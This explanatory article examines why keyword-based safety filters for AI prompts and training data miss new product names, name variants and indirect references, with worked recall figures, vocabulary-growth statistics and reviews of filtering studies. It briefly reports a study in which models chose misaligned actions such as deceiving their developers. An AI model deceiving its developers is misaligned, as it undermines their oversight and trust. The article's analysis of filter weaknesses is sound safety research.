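# Why keyword-based safety filters miss new names, model numbers and references

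## What does a keyword-based safety filter do, and in what ways can it miss?

A keyword-based safety filter compares text with a blocklist, which is a fixed list of words, names or patterns, and acts on any text that contains an entry. Operators of internet forums and chat rooms have long used such filters to mask swear words, and developers now use them to check what users type to AI models and what the models write. The method is popular because matching takes very little computation, the same text always gets the same result, and whoever maintains the list can identify the entry that stopped a message.

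A keyword filter has no information beyond its list, so it passes a text on a forbidden subject if the writer used words that nobody had entered. Names are the clearest example, because companies and researchers coin them for products, software and drugs all the time, while everyday vocabulary changes slowly. Deliberate evasion also defeats keyword rules, but the misses discussed here come from people who write normally, with no filter in mind.

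### From text to decision

The program first normalises the text, removing differences that should not matter. It changes capitals to lower case, replaces unusual characters with plain ones and collapses double spaces. Some filters also reduce each word to its dictionary form (lemmatisation), so that an entry for "weapon" also covers "weapons".

The filter then compares the text with each entry on its list, and what it finds depends on the matching rule. A whole-word rule requires a word boundary on each side of the entry. If the entry is "GPT-4", the name of a model OpenAI released in 2023, this rule finds it in "we used GPT-4 for this" but misses "GPT-4o", another OpenAI model, because the "o" continues the word. A substring rule looks for the same characters anywhere, so it finds both, but it also finds short entries inside unrelated longer words. The *Keyword Blocklist* documentation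 from PromptGate, a small vendor, gives the example of "foo" matching "foobar". A pattern matches any text of a given form, so "GPT, a hyphen, then any number" would have caught "GPT-5" before OpenAI released a model with that name.

Last, if the program finds a match, it can block the whole text, delete the matching words, or send the text to a person or a slower system for review. If it finds no match, it lets the text through.

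NVIDIA uses this procedure in Cosmos, its family of models that generate video for training robots and self-driving cars. The keyword stage checks a user's written description of a scene before any video is generated. According to NVIDIA's *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025), the program reduces words to their dictionary forms using a lexical database of English, compares them with a hard-coded list of explicit and objectionable words, and rejects the entire prompt if any word matches. Prompts that pass go to Aegis, a language model that NVIDIA trained to classify the passage as a whole. Aegis sorts prompts into categories of harm such as violence and weapons, and the system treats anything outside those categories as safe.

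A public copy of the code, under a copyright notice from NVIDIA (2025), has the keyword stage in finer steps:

1. Convert the prompt to plain characters.
2. Compare it with the main list, then restore any word that also stands on an allowlist of permitted words.
3. Lemmatise the prompt and repeat the comparison.
4. Search the original wording, ignoring capitals, for whole-word matches with a second list.
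5. Block the prompt with an explanatory message if any of these checks finds a match.

When no check finds a match, the code returns the message "Input is safe". Strictly, the program has established only that no entry matched.

NVIDIA's page for a newer model in the family, *cosmos3-nano-reasoner*, still describes a "lemmatized and whole-word keyword search" that runs before the classifier. The 2025 paper presents the keyword list as the first line of defence, while NVIDIA's catalogue entry, *Cosmos 1.0 Guardrail*, describes "human-curated keywords" for corner cases. The list consists mainly of objectionable vocabulary, so new product names are probably not its main problem. A filter that searched for a list of names in the same way would be far more likely to miss new ones. Lemmatisation does little to help, because a database of ordinary English will generally have no entry for a name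 a company coined last month.

Developers use keyword filters at several points. Cosmos checks both the user's prompt and a longer "upsampled" version written by a language model, and NVIDIA's *Cosmos Guardrail* lists both as inputs to the blocklist. The longer version may contain words that the user never typed. Amazon's cloud service offers filters for prompts and model responses, and AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* suggests using them for competitor and product names as well as profanity. These filters use exact matching, so they miss variants of a name that aren't on the list. Developers also run lists over training data to remove documents before a model learns from them. A miss there is harder to fix than a miss on a single prompt, because the model has already learned from the text by the time anyone notices.

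### Counting the errors

Suppose a filter reads 1,000 documents, of which 100 contain the sensitive material that it exists to catch. The counts are invented.

| | Sensitive | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter catches | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Filter lets through | 40 | 880 | 920 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The 40 sensitive documents that got through are misses, or false negatives. The 20 harmless documents that the filter stopped are over-blocking, or false positives. Two ratios summarise the performance:

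- Recall is the share of the sensitive documents that the filter catches: 60 / 100, or 60%.
- Precision is the share of the caught documents that really are sensitive: 60 / 80, or 75%.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. The filter handles 940 of the 1,000 documents correctly, but a filter that catches nothing would still handle 900 correctly.

Improving recall often reduces precision, and vice versa. Switching from whole-word to substring matching can catch some of the 40 missed documents, but it will usually add to the 20 false alarms. Misses are also harder to find than false alarms. An operator can read the 80 flagged documents in an afternoon and calculate the precision, but the 40 misses are scattered among 920 documents that nobody has a reason to open.

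New names make this worse. If, a year later, 30 of the 60 sensitive documents that the filter used to catch refer to a newer product by its new name, and the 1,000 documents are otherwise the same, the filter catches 30 sensitive documents and misses 70. Recall has halved to 30%. The review queue also shrinks from 80 documents to 50, which the operator could easily mistake for an improvement.

### Four sources of misses

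A keyword filter can miss names that did not exist when the author wrote its list. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that the company released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. However careful they were, someone compiling a list in 2025 could have covered that name only by a lucky guess at the pattern.

A list can also miss names that were already in use when it was written, because it contains only what its curators knew or looked up. An office administrator listing AI models in early 2025 would have thought of ChatGPT and Gemini but might well have left out Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba that engineers had been downloading since 2023. An engineer asked to check the list would have spotted the gap in a minute.

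A third source of misses is a listed thing that appears under a variant of its name or under a different name. Anthropic sells one of its Claude models as Claude Fable 5, but Anthropic's *Claude Fable* gives "claude-fable-5" as the identifier, a code that picks out one thing, for programmers to use when requesting it. An exact-match entry with spaces will not match a string with hyphens. Even a different kind of hyphen can prevent a match. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* has an ordinary hyphen in the title and a non-breaking one in the body text, which look alike on a screen but are different characters to a program. Normalisation fixes this if it converts one hyphen to the other, but not if it only drops the unfamiliar character.

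It is harder for a filter to catch a listed thing that has a second, unrelated name. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic unveils Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 ahead of potential IPO*, Anthropic built Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on the same underlying model and distinguishes them by their safety restrictions and by who may use them. An entry for "Fable" won't match "Mythos", and normalisation can't connect the two words, so someone who knows the names are related has to add the second one.

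Fourth, a writer can refer to a thing without naming it, often just as a matter of good style. In Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026), the reporter sometimes refers to GPT-6 Astra as 前世代, "the previous generation". For example, the reporter writes that input and output cost 20% less than in the previous generation, in a sentence that contains no string a list of model names could match. Adding "previous generation" to the list would make the filter match unrelated text, since people also use the phrase for things like phones and game consoles.

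These sources overlap. For example, the bare word "Fable" is a new name for a list from 2025 and a variant for a list that already has "Claude Fable 5".

### A list from early 2025 meets the autumn of 2026

Suppose a company wants to remove references to particular AI models from its documents before sharing them. In early 2025 an employee lists six terms to filter: GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek-R1. The filter ignores capitalization and matches whole words. In the autumn of 2026 it checks three sentences, invented for this example, and flags none of them.

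| Sentence | Closest entry | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| "We reran the audit with GPT-6 Astra." | GPT-4 | The number differs, and no entry contains "Astra" |
| "Fable finished the migration overnight." | Claude | The writer left out the family name |
| "Legal asked about the model OpenAI shelved in September." | None | The sentence contains no model name |

The GPT-6 miss is the easiest to fix. A pattern written in 2025 for "GPT" followed by any number would have caught the sentence. If an employee had instead added the full name "GPT-6 Astra" on release day, that entry would not have matched GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI announced less than eleven weeks later, on 17 November.

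The pattern works only when people write "GPT", and they soon stop. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) shortens the name to "Astra" within a few lines. Adding "Astra" as an entry catches the short form, but it also catches mentions of the Opel Astra, a car sold for decades. Nor can the entry distinguish between models that share the name. Axios used "Astra" for GPT-6 Astra in early September, a report on the shelved successor used it for GPT-6.1 Astra by the end of that month, and Mynavi News used it for GPT-6.2 Astra in November. This hardly matters to a company that wants to block every model name, but it matters a great deal to one that wants to block talk of an unreleased model while allowing talk of the released one.

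The entry "Claude" has stayed useful longer than the rest of the list. Because it names the whole model family, it still catches "Claude Fable 5.2" more than a year and a half later. It misses references when journalists and users leave out "Claude". Goel (2026), in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities*, writes "Fable" on its own and mentions smaller models "such as Haiku, Sonnet or Opus". All four names are common English words, so a filter that lists them and ignores capitals will predictably over-block, stopping text about Aesop's fables or poetry lessons.

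No entry for a model name would catch the sentence about the shelved model, because it describes the model without naming it. The description is accurate. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that OpenAI announced on Monday 28 September that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. A reader who follows the news will recognise the model. The filter would need that news and the date of the sentence, because "in September" refers to a different month a year later. An entry for "OpenAI" would catch the sentence, but it would also catch every invoice and press cutting that mentions the company.

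## Why can no list contain every name it would need?

A blocklist is finite and only as recent as its last edit, while people keep naming new things. Nobody can list a name before it exists, so a list that was complete on Monday may be incomplete by Friday even though its author made no mistake. A pattern such as "GPT" followed by any number can match some future names, but nobody could have written a pattern that predicted the name "Astra".

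This only proves there will be a gap. A list can miss one obscure name a year and still be good enough for almost any purpose, but it is close to useless if it misses half the names people are currently discussing. The size of the gap depends mostly on how fast names appear and how soon the list's maintainer hears about them.

### What more reading turns up

The obvious way to build a list is to read a large sample of text and write down every relevant name. Linguists have studied how this kind of collecting goes for words in general. They take a corpus, which is a body of text, and compare the number of different words in it (the vocabulary, V) with its total length in words (n). The result roughly follows Heaps' law:

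V = K · n^β

The constant K depends on the language and the kind of text. The exponent β lies between 0 and 1, and *Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition* (2026) gives its typical range as 0.4 to 0.6. *Detecting Historical Turning Points in Italian Media* (2026) reports a value of about 0.5 for a corpus of Italian news.

With β = 0.5, doubling the amount of text increases the vocabulary by about 41%, because 2^0.5 is about 1.41. At the ends of the typical range for β, the increase is 32% or 52%. If β is 0.5 and K is 50, one million words of text contain 50,000 different words, two million contain about 70,700 and four million contain 100,000. Doubling the size of a list collected in this way therefore requires reading four times as much text, and there will still be more words to find.

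The growth continues because a few words are very common and a huge number are rare. A reader meets the common words in the first few pages and then keeps running into new rare ones. According to Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the thousandth most common word appears about a thousandth as often as the most common one. *Complex systems approach to natural language* (2024) explains that Heaps' law follows from Zipf's law under some mild extra assumptions.

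Many of the rare words are names. *Lexical and Statistical Analysis of Bangla Newspaper and Literature* (2026) used software to pick out the proper nouns in a newspaper corpus of about 844 million words and a literary corpus of about 102 million. Proper nouns made up about 0.42% of the newspaper corpus and 0.19% of the literary one. Technical writing also contains rare terms. *Heaps' Law in GPT-Neo Large Language Model Emulated Corpora* (2023) found that abstracts of medical papers fitted Heaps' law closely but gained vocabulary slightly faster than usual, possibly because they contain so much jargon.

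Heaps' law is an approximation that tends to overstate vocabulary growth in very large corpora. *Quadratic Term Correction on Heaps' Law* (2025) argues that a single fixed exponent doesn't fully describe real texts. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) cites an analysis of texts of about 100,000 to a billion words, in which the exponent didn't rise with length in any language. In *Verifying Heaps' law using Google Books Ngram data* (2016), the exponent fell as the corpus grew, and a model with a finite stock of 3.97 million words eventually stopped producing new ones.

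A list could hold every word only if the stock of words were finite. That was an assumption of the model, which used word frequencies from 2000 and so couldn't include anything coined later. *Stochastic model for the vocabulary growth in natural languages* (2012) models vocabulary growth with a finite core vocabulary and an unlimited supply of other words. *Languages cool as they expand* (2012) makes a similar division between a "kernel lexicon" and an unlimited lexicon that includes specialised words. On this view, a list of product names can't come close to completeness the way a list of common swear words can.

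Heaps' law describes how slowly a reader comes across words that are already in use, not how fast people coin new ones, because it still holds when the words of a corpus are shuffled into random order. It is therefore a good guide to names that existed when the list was written but that its author had never come across.

### The chance that the next name is unlisted

For a filter, the number of missing names matters less than how often people use them. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed a way to estimate this while breaking German ciphers at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. The Good–Turing estimate needs only two counts from a sample:

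chance that the next item is unseen ≈ items seen exactly once / all items seen

Suppose an analyst reads a stack of documents and records 200 mentions of AI models. The counts are invented.

| Times the name appeared | Different names | Mentions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 5 | 10 | 50 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 |
| Total | 55 | 200 |

Thirty of the 55 names appeared only once in the 200 mentions, so there is about a 15% chance (30 / 200) that the next mention is of a name the analyst hasn't seen. A blocklist of all 55 names would catch every mention in the sample but miss roughly one in seven later mentions.

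This works because each mention in the sample can stand in for the next one the analyst will read. If we remove one mention, its name will be missing from the other 199 only if it appeared once in the sample. When we repeat this for each of the 200 mentions, the removed name is missing from the rest 30 times.

The estimate also fits with Heaps' law. The slope of the Heaps curve, β · V / n, is the chance that the next word is new. Good–Turing puts the same chance at the number of words seen once divided by n. Setting the two equal gives:

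words seen once = β · V

With β = 0.5, about half of the different words in a corpus appear only once. The analyst's sample is close to that, with 30 of its 55 names appearing only once. If half of the names in someone's notes appear only once, many more names remain to be found, although each may be rare.

Good–Turing assumes that the next mention comes from the same pool as the sample. This is reasonable for another document from the same month, but much less so for one written a year later, because people will by then be discussing models that had no name when the analyst was reading. The 15% estimate is therefore likely to be too low while people are still coining names, and the error grows as the list ages.

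### The gap in a list that someone maintains

Most organisations update their lists, so the fair comparison is with a maintained list. Suppose r relevant names appear each month, the maintainer takes L months to notice a name, and updates go out every T months.

Immediately after an update, the list lacks every name from the last L months, because the maintainer hasn't noticed those yet. That is r · L names. The number then rises by r each month until the next update, when it has reached r · (L + T). Since it rises steadily, the average is halfway between the two:

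average gap = r · (L + T/2)

If 20 new names appear each month, the maintainer takes a month to notice each one, and the list is updated quarterly, then the list is missing an average of 20 × (1 + 1.5), or 50 names. The number rises from 20 just after an update to 80 just before the next one. Monthly updates would reduce the average to 30. Even continuous updates would leave 20 names missing, because the maintainer can't add names they haven't heard of.

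The formula doesn't include the length of the list, so a team that has worked for ten years has the same average gap as a team that has worked for one, if names keep coming at the same rate. The formula also assumes that the maintainer eventually notices every name. If one name in ten is never noticed, the gap grows by two names a month beyond the 50.

At 20 new names a month, 1,200 names appear in five years, and a list missing 50 of them lacks about 4%. If people mentioned all 1,200 equally often, the filter would miss about 4% of mentions.

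But people often talk about a thing most when it is new. A product gets its reviews and first bug reports within weeks of release, and a software flaw gets its warnings while administrators are still installing the fix. Suppose each name gets 40% of its lifetime mentions in its first two and a half months. If names arrive at a steady rate, names of that age also account for about 40% of the mentions in current text. Halfway between quarterly updates, the list lacks exactly those names. The filter then misses about 40% of the mentions even though its list holds 96% of the names.

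The 40% is invented, and the real figure must vary a great deal with the kind of text. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) summarizes a report by Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models for anyone to download. According to the report, the most advanced models attract "likes" in the weeks after release, but none of the 25 most downloaded models was published in 2026, and 13 dated from 2022. New names would therefore probably cause more misses in a filter applied to news or chat than in one applied to software configuration files, where an old model's name can stay in use for years.

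### How fast registers add names

Public registers give some idea of r in practice. The best documented is the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) list, which assigns a number to each publicly reported software flaw. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) shows 17,004 new records in October 2026, four times the 4,235 of October 2025. Its monthly counts add up to about 47,800 records for 2025 and about 100,900 for 2026 up to 21 November.

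Epoch AI notes that a large jump coincided with Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 of Claude Mythos Preview, which the company said could find vulnerabilities on its own. Changes in record-keeping also affect the counts. After the Linux project gained the right to issue CVE numbers in February 2024, it began assigning them to thousands of bug fixes carried over to older versions of its software. Whatever causes an increase, a filter's maintainer faces the same number of new identifiers.

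Even specialists underestimated the rise. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026), the non-profit Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams forecast a median of 59,427 new CVEs for the year, with a 90% interval from about 30,000 to 118,000. By Epoch AI's counts, the total passed that median in September.

As r grows, an update schedule that used to be adequate can become inadequate. With quarterly updates and a one-month delay, the average gap is about 10,600 identifiers at the October 2025 rate and about 42,500 at the October 2026 rate. To get back to the earlier gap, the maintainer would have to cut L + T/2 from 2.5 months to about 0.6. More frequent updates alone can't do that, because they shorten only T, and L by itself is one month.

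The people who maintain the registers have the same problem. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs a database that adds details such as severity scores and lists of affected products to CVE records. NIST (2026) reports that it processed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still couldn't keep up. Since 15 April 2026 it has given priority to records that meet certain criteria, and it still lists the others but doesn't schedule them for immediate work. Anyone who uses these details to build a blocklist of vulnerable products will therefore find some of them missing.

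A name can also circulate before a register has an entry for it. *WordPress Exploitation Underway (CVE-2026-63030)* (Ullrich, 2026) describes a flaw that the security company Searchlight Cyber announced in July 2026 as "wp2shell", before it had a CVE number. A list copied from the register every hour would have missed early discussion that used only the nickname, and so would a pattern for CVE numbers.

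New psychoactive substances, drugs that often appear on the market before the law covers them, arrive far more slowly. *NPS still being detected in Europe* (Drink and Drugs News, 2026) cites European Union Drugs Agency (EUDA) figures showing that 50 substances were reported for the first time in 2025, about one a week, which brought the number under monitoring to 1,050. One person could keep the list up to date at that rate.

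A single miss may matter more here, though, because some of the new substances are potent synthetic opioids. Lorraine Nolan, the agency's executive director, told Euronews (2026) that these drugs can emerge quickly, often without users knowing what they are taking. Those users can't name the drug, so even an up-to-date list would not catch their messages about it.

CAS, a division of the American Chemical Society, says its register contains over 290 million substances. In late 2014, it reported adding about 15,000 a day. A newer official rate is hard to find, but CAS reported a total of more than 279 million in about November 2024. The register has therefore grown by about 11 million in roughly two years, which is again about 15,000 a day, although both totals are rounded.

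AI models fall between the drugs and the chemicals. Hugging Face (2026) reported more than 2 million public models in 2025, nearly double the number a year earlier. theCUBE Research's *Open Models Are Becoming Infrastructure, Not Just Alternatives* (2026) gives 2.43 million for January 2026 and 2.96 million for August, and Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* now lists over 3 million.

The table applies the gap formula to each register, with quarterly updates and a one-month delay in noticing.

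| Register | Basis for the rate | New entries per month | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| New psychoactive substances (EU) | 50 in 2025 | about 4 | about 10 |
| Software vulnerabilities (CVE) | October 2026 | 17,004 | about 42,500 |
| Public models on Hugging Face | January to August 2026 | about 76,000 | about 190,000 |
| Chemical substances (CAS) | about 15,000 a day | about 456,000 | about 1.1 million |

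The larger gaps are overestimates for most filters, because r counts only relevant names. Many models on Hugging Face are modified copies of others. According to the company's report, quoted by Constellation Research (2026), people added 180 to 210 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen every day in the first seven months of 2026. A single filter entry for "Qwen" catches every copy that keeps "Qwen" as a separate word in its name.

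The copies do show one reason why new names keep appearing. *Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition* describes the theory of the "adjacent possible", in which each new thing makes further new things possible. Once Alibaba releases a model, thousands of people can modify it and name their versions.

### Where the argument stops working

The argument fails for closed sets. If a hospital wants to remove the names of 300 patients from a report on a finished trial, it can list all 300, and nobody will join the trial later. A company can also list all five suppliers that bid for a contract last year if it needs to hide who they were. In these cases r is zero, so once the maintainer has every name, the gap stays at zero however rarely anyone updates the list.

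That helps only if the set of names is fixed as well as the set of things. A patient listed as Katherine may appear in a nurse's notes as Kate. The problem is larger for chemicals. CAS points out that people may refer to one substance by its formula or by a generic, systematic, common or trade name. A manufacturer can also launch a new brand of an old drug, which adds a name without adding a substance. CAS gives each substance a unique number to avoid this confusion, but the number helps a filter only when writers use it, and hardly anyone writes caffeine's number, 58-08-2, in a message about coffee.

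Some sets also seem fixed until somebody adds to them. A list of every drug under EU monitoring at the end of 2024 was missing 50 substances a year later. The list can still be complete for a filter that only has to find the drugs monitored on that date, but it can't be complete for one that has to find new psychoactive substances.

Another objection is that most new names don't matter. At a forum held by the CVE Program (2026), the security researcher Jerry Gamblin argued that CVE is a naming system and that its growth is no cause for panic, because only a small share of records ever needs urgent action. Downloads of AI models are even more lopsided. According to The AI Wire, 1.5% of the model collections on Hugging Face (about 44,000 of 2.96 million) account for 99.2% of downloads, so a manageable list could cover nearly all downloads.

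This is a good reason not to try to list every name, and it probably means that many ordinary filters work well enough. It is less useful on the day a name appears, when the maintainer has no download figures and has to guess whether the new item will become popular. It doesn't help at all when the filter exists to catch something obscure, such as a drug that only a few laboratories have identified or a project that a company hasn't announced.

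The argument is also about individual names, but a filter usually reads whole documents. A report that mentions GPT-6 Astra may also mention Claude, and if "Claude" is on the list, the filter stops the report. Suppose each name in a document has a 60% chance of being listed, independently of the others. The filter would then have a 60% chance of catching a document with one name and about a 94% chance (1 − 0.4³) of catching a document with three.

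A list will usually do worse than that on real documents, because the names in them are not independent. Someone comparing this month's models will mention several new ones, and a list that lacks one will probably lack the others. Short messages often contain only one name, so the list has only one chance to match. A maintainer can add general words such as "model" or "opioid" to catch more of these cases, but those words will also block a lot of harmless text.

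Other listed words in a document can make up for a missing name only if the filter blocks the whole text or sends it for review. Many filters delete the matching words and pass on the rest. With the early-2025 list, such a filter would remove "Claude" from the sentence "We moved from Claude to GPT-6 Astra in October" but leave "GPT-6 Astra".

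## What have working lists been found to miss?

Researchers have tested several working keyword lists on real text. One caught about 98% of the documents its makers wanted it to catch, while another caught about 30%. The lists differ in quality, but much of the gap comes from how the researchers chose their test documents.

### A biology list with 98% recall

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to train language models that know little about biological weapons. As a fairly harmless substitute, they used published knowledge about viruses and laboratory techniques that has some bearing on such weapons. They took it from WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a research collection that separates 24,453 papers containing this knowledge from 66,360 papers on general biology.

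They built the blocklist in three steps:

1. Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, read 15,231 of the sensitive papers and extracted scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary text.
2. The same model looked at each term on its own and kept it only if it was relevant to biological risk.
3. The researchers dropped terms that were too common in general biology. For every term they kept, sensitive papers made up at least 40% of its occurrences.

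The final list has 6,178 terms. A random sample of 100 includes broad terms such as "viral evolution" and "bioinformatics", the name of a commercial laboratory kit, and "kc207813", which looks like a genetic sequence identifier. The filter catches any document that contains at least two of the listed terms.

The researchers set some of the papers aside for testing. The main text of *Deep Ignorance* says the terms came from all 24,453 papers, but the more detailed appendix says they came from only the 15,231 in the training portion. The appendix is probably right. The difference matters because a list made from every paper would have drawn on the test papers too.

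O'Brien and colleagues report results for two test sets. The document counts for the smaller set are sums of the groups that they list.

| Test set | Sensitive documents | Harmless documents | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP papers and rewritten versions | 9,782 | 12,884 | 98.02% | 58.28% |
| The same, plus web pages | 10,809 | 19,521 | 98.21% | 44.02% |

The web pages added to the test can't show what the list misses, because the researchers took them from pages the list had already caught and then had Llama judge which were really sensitive. Including them makes the list look slightly better at finding sensitive material, but both rows imply about 194 missed documents. All 6,637 of the extra harmless pages count as false alarms, so the second row only adds information about over-blocking on the web.

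That leaves the first row as the evidence on recall. Only a quarter of its sensitive documents are original papers. The rest are versions that a Llama model rewrote as magazine-style articles, lecture transcripts or exams, which the researchers added because sensitive knowledge on the web doesn't always appear in papers. However, they told the model to keep all technical terminology in the articles and lectures, so a list of technical terms will naturally do well on those.

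The 98% measures how well a list made from part of a collection catches the rest of that collection, including rewritten versions. This is close to the ideal case for the Good–Turing estimate, in which the next document comes from the same pool as the sample. A document that explains the same biology in everyday language, or covers a virus discovered later, is outside that pool.

### The same list on 410 million web pages

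The list caught 8.42% of the roughly 410 million documents in the main training data, or about 34.5 million, and let through about 375 million. O'Brien and colleagues did not score the filter on this data because labelling enough of it would have been too difficult. If one in 10,000 of the documents that got through contained sensitive material, the filter would have missed 37,500 documents, and the test results do not rule that out.

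In some versions of the filter, a classifier checks the documents that the list has caught. It is a fine-tuned copy of ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that reads text but doesn't write it. The researchers trained it on 198,184 documents, a mix of WMDP papers, rewritten versions and web pages that Llama had labelled. The classifier splits long documents into chunks and removes the whole document if any chunk scores above 0.0105 on a scale where 1 means certainly sensitive, which is a very cautious threshold.

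Even so, the classifier released almost half of the documents that the list had caught in the data for the final stage of training. The list alone would have removed 9.36% of that data, and the two together removed 4.96%. With the threshold at 0.5, they removed only 2.02% of the final-stage data and 0.94% of the main training data. If the classifier is roughly right at that threshold, only about one in nine documents that the list caught in the main data was sensitive, so the list's precision there would be far below the 44% in the test.

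The classifier receives only documents with at least two listed terms, so it can correct the list's false alarms but not its misses. It can also add misses by releasing sensitive documents that the list had correctly caught. Many false alarms remain after both stages. The removed documents included a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament cancelled in 2020 and a report on oil prices, both of which mention Covid-19.

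### What the filtering did to the models

O'Brien and colleagues then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data and gave them the WMDP biology test. Many of its multiple-choice questions are easy to guess, and always picking the longest answer gets 46% right. The researchers therefore used the 868 questions that remained after they removed the easiest to guess, as well as a format in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

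| Training data | Multiple choice | Answers rated separately | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% |
| List only | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% |
| List, with the classifier in the final stage | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% |

In the format with separate ratings, the filtered models score about 25% on the biology questions, the same as random guessing, and they lost little or no general knowledge. They also resisted relearning the material through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant biology text, over ten times as much as models with earlier safeguards had withstood.

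The researchers take the near-chance scores as a sign that the filter's recall was high enough. This is reasonable indirect evidence, because a model trained on many missed documents would probably have scored higher. The multiple-choice scores are harder to interpret because they stay well above 25%, which could mean that some sensitive text got through or that the models were guessing from the wording of the options.

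The test also misses the same things as the list, because its questions came from papers in the WMDP collection. If the filter had let through every document about a virus discovered after the experts assembled that collection, the models could have learned a lot about the virus without scoring any higher on the test.

Filtering the training data also doesn't stop a model from using what it reads later. When the researchers gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it and did well. A model with a search tool could learn about a new virus in the same way.

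### A hand-made list about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models behave worse because their training data contains so many stories and warnings about dangerous AI. For this they needed a version of the data with most discussion of AI removed, so they filtered it using a list they wrote by hand.

Their list has 685 terms in nine categories and works by two rules.

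| Rule | Categories and number of terms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instant: one term is enough | Fictional AI characters (32), AI safety organisations (29), AI laboratories (9), general AI terms (151) | "Skynet" |
| Two-stage: the document needs a term for an intelligent entity and a term from another category | Intelligent entities (128), with negative verbs (172), negative adjectives (112), negative nouns (19) or terms for existential risk (33) | "robot" and "deceives" |

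The second rule is broad because its two terms can appear anywhere in the document. Its negative nouns include "goals", so it would match even a positive report on robots playing football.

To develop the list, Tice and colleagues labelled 529 documents, 230 of which described AI or some other non-human intelligence in conflict with people. They wanted the filter to catch all 230 while removing less than 10% of the training data. It removed 9.30% of the main training data and 7.88% of the data for a later stage. It is less certain that the filter caught all 230 documents, because they don't report the final list's recall. They give 100% recall as a design criterion and say that the pipeline aims to capture "nearly all negative portrayals of AI".

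Even a perfect score would not have proved much, because the researchers were trying to fit the list to those documents. Anyone can reach 100% on 230 documents by opening each one the list missed and adding a word from it to the list. A perfect score on 230 new documents would still be compatible with a true miss rate of about 1%.

The list did catch a lot of relevant text, enough to change how the models behaved. On questions drawn from articles about AI safety, the model trained on unfiltered data chose the misaligned action, such as deceiving its developers, 45% of the time, compared with 31% for the model trained on filtered data. On questions drawn from a textbook, the figures were 40% and 22%. However, the filter's recall can't be calculated from these results.

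The list caught documents mostly through general vocabulary. More documents matched the rule about intelligent entities and negative words than any other, and the most frequent individual matches included "machine learning", "transformers" and "neural networks". This makes the list more durable than if it relied on its nine names of AI laboratories. An article about a laboratory founded next year will probably call its product a large language model, or use "AI" near "dangerous", so the filter will catch it even though the laboratory's name isn't on the list. The filter would miss the sentence "Fable finished the migration overnight" because it has no such words.

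Broad filtering also led to over-blocking. One removed document was a podcast transcript that mostly advertised a course on professional networking, then remarked that humans would fight any rival intelligent species. The instant rule matches the word "transformer" regardless of capitalization, so it presumably also removed pages about electrical transformers. Tice and colleagues accept this because they were running an experiment, and they say their approach is probably unsuitable for training a commercial model.

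### Reddit posts that lack the expected words

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) got much worse results from a keyword rule in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, a study of arguments about AI on Reddit. They used keywords to find posts rather than block them, but the matching works the same way, and a post the rule passes over is a miss in either case.

The researchers could either collect every post from communities devoted to the conflict or select posts by keyword. They tested the keywords, which included insults and slogans such as "AI slop", "clanker" and "luddite", on a random sample of 382 posts from these communities. A strict rule kept a post if it contained a phrase specific to the conflict, or a general AI term with a suitable context word. A second rule was more permissive.

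The strict rule kept 113 of the 382 posts (29.6%), and the permissive one kept 156 (40.8%). Given the sample size, the strict rule would probably keep between 25% and 34% of all such posts. Zhang and colleagues abandoned keywords and collected everything.

They explain that people often express the conflict through images, memes, titles and implicit references, or rely on the name of the community to make their meaning clear. Someone posting in a forum called "antiai" has no need to mention AI. A post that says "look what they've done to the library's poster" is perfectly clear to the forum's readers, but it contains nothing that a list of conflict terms could match. (The example is invented.)

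The 29.6% only approximates recall, because the 382 posts counted as relevant based on where people had posted them, and the researchers didn't check for this purpose that each one was about AI. Some were presumably jokes, greetings or complaints about moderators. If a quarter of the sample was off-topic and the strict rule correctly ignored all of it, the rule would have caught 113 of about 287 relevant posts, or 39%, which is still poor. Recall would reach 60% only if about half of the posts were off-topic.

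### What guardrails flag after the filters have finished

Another way to look for misses is to run a second system over the text the first one let through. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) did this with four filters for training data in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*. Two are word lists, one of racist and misogynist slurs (HateBase) and one of sexual vocabulary (Shutterstock). The other two, Dolma and HateBERT, are classifiers for toxic or abusive language.

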